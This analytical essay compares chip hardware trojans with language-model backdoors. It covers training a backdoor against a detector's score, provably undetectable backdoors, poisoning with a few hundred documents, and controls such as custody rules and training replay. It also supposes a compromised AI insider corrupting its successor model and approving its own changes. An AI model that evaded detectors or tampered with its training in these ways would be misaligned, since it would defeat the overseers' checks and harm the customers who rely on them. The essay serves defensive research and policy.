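Finding where a model recognises a trigger may not show how to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely prevented the change of language. The researchers had more success with features in the main stream of information passing between layers. Similarly, when Khilar restored every weight that the detector had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. No block of four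 consecutive layers was essential to the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

A model backdoor can still be small if an attacker edits the weights directly. Khilar cites one attack that changed about 0.00002% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model and worked more than 93% of the time.

The third premise is therefore true of most trojans but only some backdoors. The argument would be stronger if it relied on the implant changing the inspector's measurements by less than they normally vary, instead of on the implant's size. Physical differences between chips hide a small trojan from a power measurement, and random differences between training runs can hide a backdoor from a statistical test.

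### An attacker who has studied the detector

Knowing the inspection method has helped chip attackers, but it doesn't guarantee success. Becker and colleagues could make their altered random-number generator pass its self-test because they knew the test's inputs. The research groups who tried to get stealthy backdoors past FANCI also knew how it worked, but the Columbia team still caught the backdoors.

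Attackers can exploit this knowledge more easily with a model, because they can train it to evade the detector. Khilar tried this by adding the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, so that training lowered the score while teaching the backdoor. The detector failed on both models at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy didn't change.

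In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where the detector looked. The penalty disrupted only the final step, which combined the results from those places into a single answer. A revised detector could report several candidates instead of one, but it would raise more false alarms, and an attacker could then train against it too.

The attacker has to choose the weights first, so an owner can keep the file and scan it again years later with a method that didn't exist when the attacker trained the model. A chip owner can do this too, but each destructive inspection uses up a chip.

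The premise also applies to some attackers more than others. A vendor or insider who controls the training can add such a penalty. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can read the same research but can't control what the developer's training rewards.

### Copies, repairs and unplanned behaviour

Several other differences affect how far experience with chips applies to models.

| | Chip | Model |
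|---|---|---|
| Copies | Differ physically, and an attacker may alter only some | Identical if their checksums match |
| Internal signals | Inspectors can measure only a few directly | Anyone with the weights can record all of them |
| Repair after manufacture or training | Rarely possible | Possible, though often unreliable |
| Unplanned behaviour | Design bugs | Common in every trained network |
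| Payload | Fixed by the circuit | May depend on the model's own choices |

Copies of a model are identical, so inspecting one file covers every copy with the same checksum. This removes the sampling problem that chip buyers face. Inspecting a file doesn't help customers who use a model through a company's servers, since the company could send some of them to a different version.

Access to internal signals helps inspectors. Microsoft's researchers found that when a trigger appears, the model's attention settles on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. If the backdoor produces a fixed response, the output also becomes much less random. The simple test that detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents* also relies on internal signals. But such tests work while the model is responding to a trigger or something close to it, so they suit monitoring a model in use better than clearing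 it beforehand.

Repair has given very mixed results. When Liu and colleagues continued training a small network that read handwritten digits, the trigger's success rate fell from over 99% to under 6%, and normal accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. In Khilar's language models, the trigger still worked 99% of the time after one round of further training on clean data. The success rate fell to 5% on average across six models when Khilar deleted from every prompt the one token of the trigger that the detector had found.

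Retraining from random weights is more drastic, and it removes a backdoor that exists only in the weights. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which this cut the success of an ordinary backdoor to under 2%. A backdoor built into the architecture still worked 96.2% of the time, because the new weights went into the same altered structure. An architectural backdoor is the closest parallel to a trojan in a chip's layout, which reappears every time a factory makes the chip.

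Unplanned behaviour makes an inspector's findings harder to interpret. A circuit that compares data with a 64-bit pattern and then opens protected memory is very unlikely to appear in a chip by accident, although someone may have put it there for debugging. But networks can acquire natural trojans during normal training, which was a problem for TrojAI's detectors. Liu and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that an input that causes an error isn't necessarily a sign of malice.

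Pan and Mishra saw the payload as the main difference between AI and hardware trojans. In their account, AI trojans mainly cause wrong predictions, while hardware trojans can also leak information or stop a machine from working. This is reasonable for programs that only classify, but a language model that writes code or controls other software can do all three. Forethought also describes backdoors in which the model chooses its own actions to suit the situation, whereas a hardware trojan can do only what the attacker built into its circuit. King and colleagues came closest to this flexibility in hardware, with a hidden mode that could run any program the attacker sent.

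A hardware trojan and a model backdoor can also occur in the same machine. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compromise both a model's weights and the chip that runs it, so that inspecting the model alone doesn't reveal the attack.

### "Cannot rule out" and "cannot detect"

The argument's conclusion, that inspection can't rule out an implant, is much weaker than the claim that inspection can't detect one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors of that type, a clean result should cut the odds that a model has one by a factor of about eight. It is much weaker evidence against types the scanner wasn't built to find. A test on 13 clean models also can't show that false alarms are rare,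 because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The stronger claim comes from cryptography. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition, under which a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, even with the full architecture and weights. "Efficient" excludes algorithms whose running time grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger.

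*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that inspectors cannot detect. If inspectors can only query the model, the trigger can be a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. If inspectors also have the weights, the proof covers certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and the attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training.

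Two papers from 2026 extend the result to more realistic networks. Choudhary and colleagues did this for image classifiers with several layers by adding random noise to the weights and hiding in it a faint pattern that carries the trigger's signal. Distinguishing these weights from ones with only the noise is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The triggers worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images. But the proof compares two noisy versions of the model, with and without the pattern. An owner with a trusted copy of the original weights would see at once that someone had changed them.

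Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved something stronger, because their result holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer has to be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses *n* input values into *m*. The attacker chooses these numbers so as to know a secret change that can be made to any input with almost no effect on the output. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is then roughly

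√(*m*/*n*)

If *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100, this is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An inspector given either an honest or a backdoored model, with equal probability, could then tell which it was at most 55% of the time.

Honest networks of this kind contain such secret changes too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The attacker's advantage is therefore knowing the secret, which may leave no trace in the weights. A hardware trojan, by contrast, is a physical difference that a perfect microscope would show. However, large language models don't normally begin with a fixed random layer, and the secret lets an attacker disguise one input as another, not make the model write flawed code. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the 2024 extension to language models relies on a form of code scrambling that is far from practical, and that even the honest models must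 contain scrambled circuits.

Defence is provably possible in some other cases. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's response to one randomly chosen trigger, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But the defender can't win efficiently for logic circuits in general, assuming that the same kind of scrambling is possible. This negative result is about circuits as mathematical objects, so in principle it applies to chip designs as well as to networks.

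Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who work only through the labels of training examples can't install a backdoor if the rule that separates triggers from other inputs is too hard to learn, because the training process has to learn that rule. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. For an easily learned rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and for a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

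Kaneko's result narrows the stronger claim but doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and an inspector with a newly delivered model usually has none. The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume an attacker who controls the weights, the function or the randomness of training. Better scanners may never be enough if the suspect is the supplier who trained the model, but none of these proofs applies to an outsider who could only add mislabelled examples to the training data.

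## Which chip defences carry over to training AI models

If scanning can't rule out a backdoor in a model from a supplier the customer distrusts, the customer can ask for control over how the supplier makes it. Chip buyers accredited factories, split designs between foundries and demanded proof that a chip's answers were correct for the same reason. All three defences have counterparts in AI training, although the counterparts don't always stop the same attackers.

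### Controlling who touches the data and the weights

An accredited chip factory limits who can open a design file and records everyone who handles it. Banerjee and Aarne propose similar rules for companies that train the most advanced models. Only a few employees could change a dataset, and every change would need approval from more than one person. The company would keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, hold copies in several places and regularly recompute their checksums. Tamper-proof logs would record how staff had filtered or converted the data. Releasing a model would also need approval from several people, and an independent party would confirm that the weights in use match the approved ones.

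Records of origin would give the address and date of every web page and the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. The model's name matters because of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. This works only if both models come from the same base model, so a developer training a model has most reason to distrust text from other models that share its base.

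A chip factory's custody record covers a limited number of files and wafers, and cleared staff handle all of them. A pretraining dataset can contain trillions of tokens from web pages whose authors no company can vet. Custody rules are therefore better suited to the later training stages, where the data is mostly private.

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against attackers with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, such as criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The highest would defend against states that can assign 1,000 people to an operation for several years and spend up to $1 billion. Only the lowest level is close to practical, because the other two need further research. A customer who fears a foreign intelligence service therefore can't yet ask a developer to meet a suitable standard.

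Some developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Banerjee and Aarne complain that the government takes no part in this and that companies lack legal protection when they share sensitive details.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay about the pace of AI development. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. To protect training from tampering, the evaluators would need to read the training data and logs, record checksums of the weights and see who approved each change. If they could only question the finished model, they would be in the same position as Lamerton and Roger's auditors, whose prompts exposed nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured.

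### How few documents a poisoner needs

Split manufacturing hides a chip's upper wiring from the first foundry, so an attacker there doesn't know where to attach a trojan. Hiding a model's design wouldn't stop a poisoner in this way, because the poisoner doesn't have to choose where in the network to put the backdoor. Training adjusts whichever weights produce the behaviour in the poisoned examples.

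*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such examples an attacker needs. It reports the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

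The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The table shows the small share of the data that those 250 documents made up.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned |
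|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they finetuned a finished model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that attack's success.

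This is strong evidence that a poisoner's task doesn't grow in proportion to the training data, at least for models of up to 13 billion weights. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, which can be far larger. Writing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than adding subtle flaws to code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

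*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly fills this gap. It describes models trained to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Backdoors planted during pretraining survived three later stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Without the trigger, the models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary testing would rarely reveal the backdoor. However, poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, roughly 30 to 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. In the reported success rates, an attack also counts as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts. It is therefore unclear whether a few hundred documents could have such a lasting effect.

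Filtering the data makes the attack harder, but perhaps not hard enough. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to publish 250,000 for 250 to get through. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens each, that is 420 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion weights, which would need about 100 trillion tokens of training data, so the poison would make up only 0.0004% of it. This assumes 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the study. Publishing 250,000 documents is also more likely to attract attention than publishing 250.

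### Dividing authority over training

A developer can still divide control over training and releasing a model. One group could control the data, another the training code and a third the decision to release the model, with nobody able to change anything alone.

Suppose 200 employees can each add training data, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt is

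1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If a second employee must approve every addition, the attack takes at least two corrupt employees, and the chance of having two or more is under 2%. But the benefit depends on whether an honest approver would recognise poisoned data. An approver who signs off thousands of files without reading them adds almost no protection.

Even careful reading may not catch poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model that knew exactly how an attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. They also cite backdoors that a model acquires by generalising from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Approval rules work better for actions that are easy to recognise, such as replacing a file of weights or switching off a filter, but they do not stop an outsider who publishes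 poisoned web pages.

Secrecy is more useful for protecting the filters than for protecting the model, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of filtering to separate teams, so that no ordinary employee understands the whole system. This resembles split manufacturing more closely and has similar drawbacks. The teams would work less efficiently and might build worse filters, and the few people who understood the whole system would have more power.

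### Repeating a training run exactly

The chip defence Zebra made an untrusted chip prove that its answer was correct. A developer could similarly try to prove that particular data and code produced particular weights. Two untampered runs of the same training usually give different weights, so rerunning the training is an unreliable check.

The difference comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. AI chips do many additions at once, and different chips combine the numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing these differences, explains that they can accumulate over a training run and change the model's weights and behaviour.

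Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, prevent the differences with software that makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order, round them the same way and generate the same random numbers. The software also keeps the training data in the same order, however many machines are used. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 chips for about a month, and published the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every 100th step.

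An auditor with one ordinary computer can replay a single step by doing the work of all 48 chips in sequence, and the result should match the original bit for bit. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so replaying all of it this way would take far too long. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

They estimate that their training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training. This leaves out the checksum that the run computed after every step. With the checksum included, training took nearly seven times as long in their measurements. They also had to train on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which performs better. All the researchers work for Gensyn, which owns the software, and an auditor needs Gensyn's proprietary library to replay a step.

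*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method with much less overhead. It records a short fingerprint of the weights after every update and replays a random 1% of the updates during training. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The developer can also keep the training method secret, which a commercial company would probably insist on.

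Checking a sample of updates by replaying them resembles inspecting a sample of chips under a microscope, except that replaying doesn't destroy what it checks. If undeclared data affects *m* updates, the chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is 0.99^*m*. That is 8% if the attacker spreads the data over 250 updates, but 78% if the attacker packs it into 25. Souly and colleagues found that densely packed poison is less effective, so the attacker would probably need more of it. Replaying 10% of the updates instead would reduce the 78% to 7%, but would take more compute.

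The low overhead comes with a significant assumption. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines and is protected mainly by its scrambled code. A determined insider with full control of the machines would have a strong reason to try.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this by proving mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma think they are usually too slow, and cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a model with a trillion weights would take about a day.

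| Method | Model size | Reported cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion weights | About 5 to 7 times slower | The company's software library |
| Random checks (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | A signing program on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 10 million weights | Just under a second per update | The cryptography |

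None of these methods shows that the training data was harmless. If the declared data included 250 poisoned documents, every replayed step would still match, just as an honest foundry would manufacture a layout that already contained a trojan. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but it does show exactly which data those biases could have come from.

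Zebra, a system for verifiable chips, starts from a description of the right calculation, so it rejects a wrong answer whatever caused it. Verifying a training run gives less protection, because a backdoor can be the correct result of running harmless code on poisoned data. It does rule out additions that the developer didn't declare. The search for a backdoor can then be limited to the declared data and code, which, unlike weights, people can read.

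Governments that want to verify each other's AI training face a harder version of the problem, because a country could run an undeclared project alongside the declared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing declared work with a data centre's power use or with the traffic between its chips. It warns that much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. A customer who receives the weights only needs to confirm that their checksum matches that of the weights at the end of the verified run. A customer who uses the model through the developer's servers also needs proof that those servers run the same weights.

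### Planted backdoors to measure the auditors

TRUST and TrojAI used test articles to measure how well inspectors found planted changes, and a developer can test its own controls the same way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest adding samples of known malicious data that the filters should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to organise larger exercises. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, and specialist companies would assume a break-in had succeeded and try to corrupt a model. The attackers would start with full access and lose some of it in each round, which would show how much protection the developer needs to stop the attacks. As a precedent, they mention a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in US military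 networks.

Such a trial could include an employee who has every necessary permission and tries to add a harmless backdoor. This would give a detection rate for insider controls, which the trusted foundry program has never had for its security clearances. As with TRUST's test articles, the rate would be much weaker evidence about kinds of backdoor that nobody had planted.

The attackers would probably have to work on a copy of the training system, since an attack on a real run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that using a copy makes the exercise less realistic. They also admit that they don't know how to test attacks on pretraining, since such attacks may not survive later stages of training. They want the results classified, with companies sharing only anonymous lessons, so customers would know as little about the scores as the public knows about TRUST's.

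### What the controls would cost, and who would run them

Accredited chip factories are expensive for the Defense Department because it orders so few chips. The few developers of the most advanced AI models can spread the cost of one carefully made model over millions of users. They also already control their own training, so they don't need the equivalent of a second factory. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to these developers partly to spare smaller ones the expense.

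For a training run that costs $100 million, random checks would add as much as $19 million if Liu and Sharma's figures held at that scale. Exact replay at five times the normal cost would add $400 million. Nobody has yet shown that either works on the largest models. Access controls and logs don't require a technical breakthrough, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow staff down, and they doubt that market pressure alone will persuade companies to adopt them.

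Some records would also be very large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 updates would take 200,000 terabytes. With exact replay, a developer can save only every hundredth copy and recompute the ones in between.

Besides cost, another objection to these controls is that the people who run them may be the ones a customer has reason to fear. The US government checks accredited foundries from outside, but an AI developer usually chooses its own approvers, keeps its own logs and decides what its auditors may see. An executive who can override security controls could also appoint a loyal approver.

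The insider may be an AI model. Developers already use their own models to write code, and many hope to automate AI research. A compromised model with access to the training system could corrupt its successor, much as Thompson's rigged compiler did. If the same model also reviewed the training data, it could approve its own changes.

One remedy is to send a checksum of each day's log to an outside organisation, so that nobody inside could later change the log without causing a mismatch. The outside organisation would also need the right to read the log, since an unaltered record of a bad decision helps only if someone examines it. Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the tampering and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it. If one engineer planted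 a backdoor alone, there would be no accomplice to report it.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work, which resembles comparing the outputs of chips from two foundries. This protects a customer against a corrupt executive at one company. It is less reliable against poisoned web pages, because several developers may have collected the same ones.
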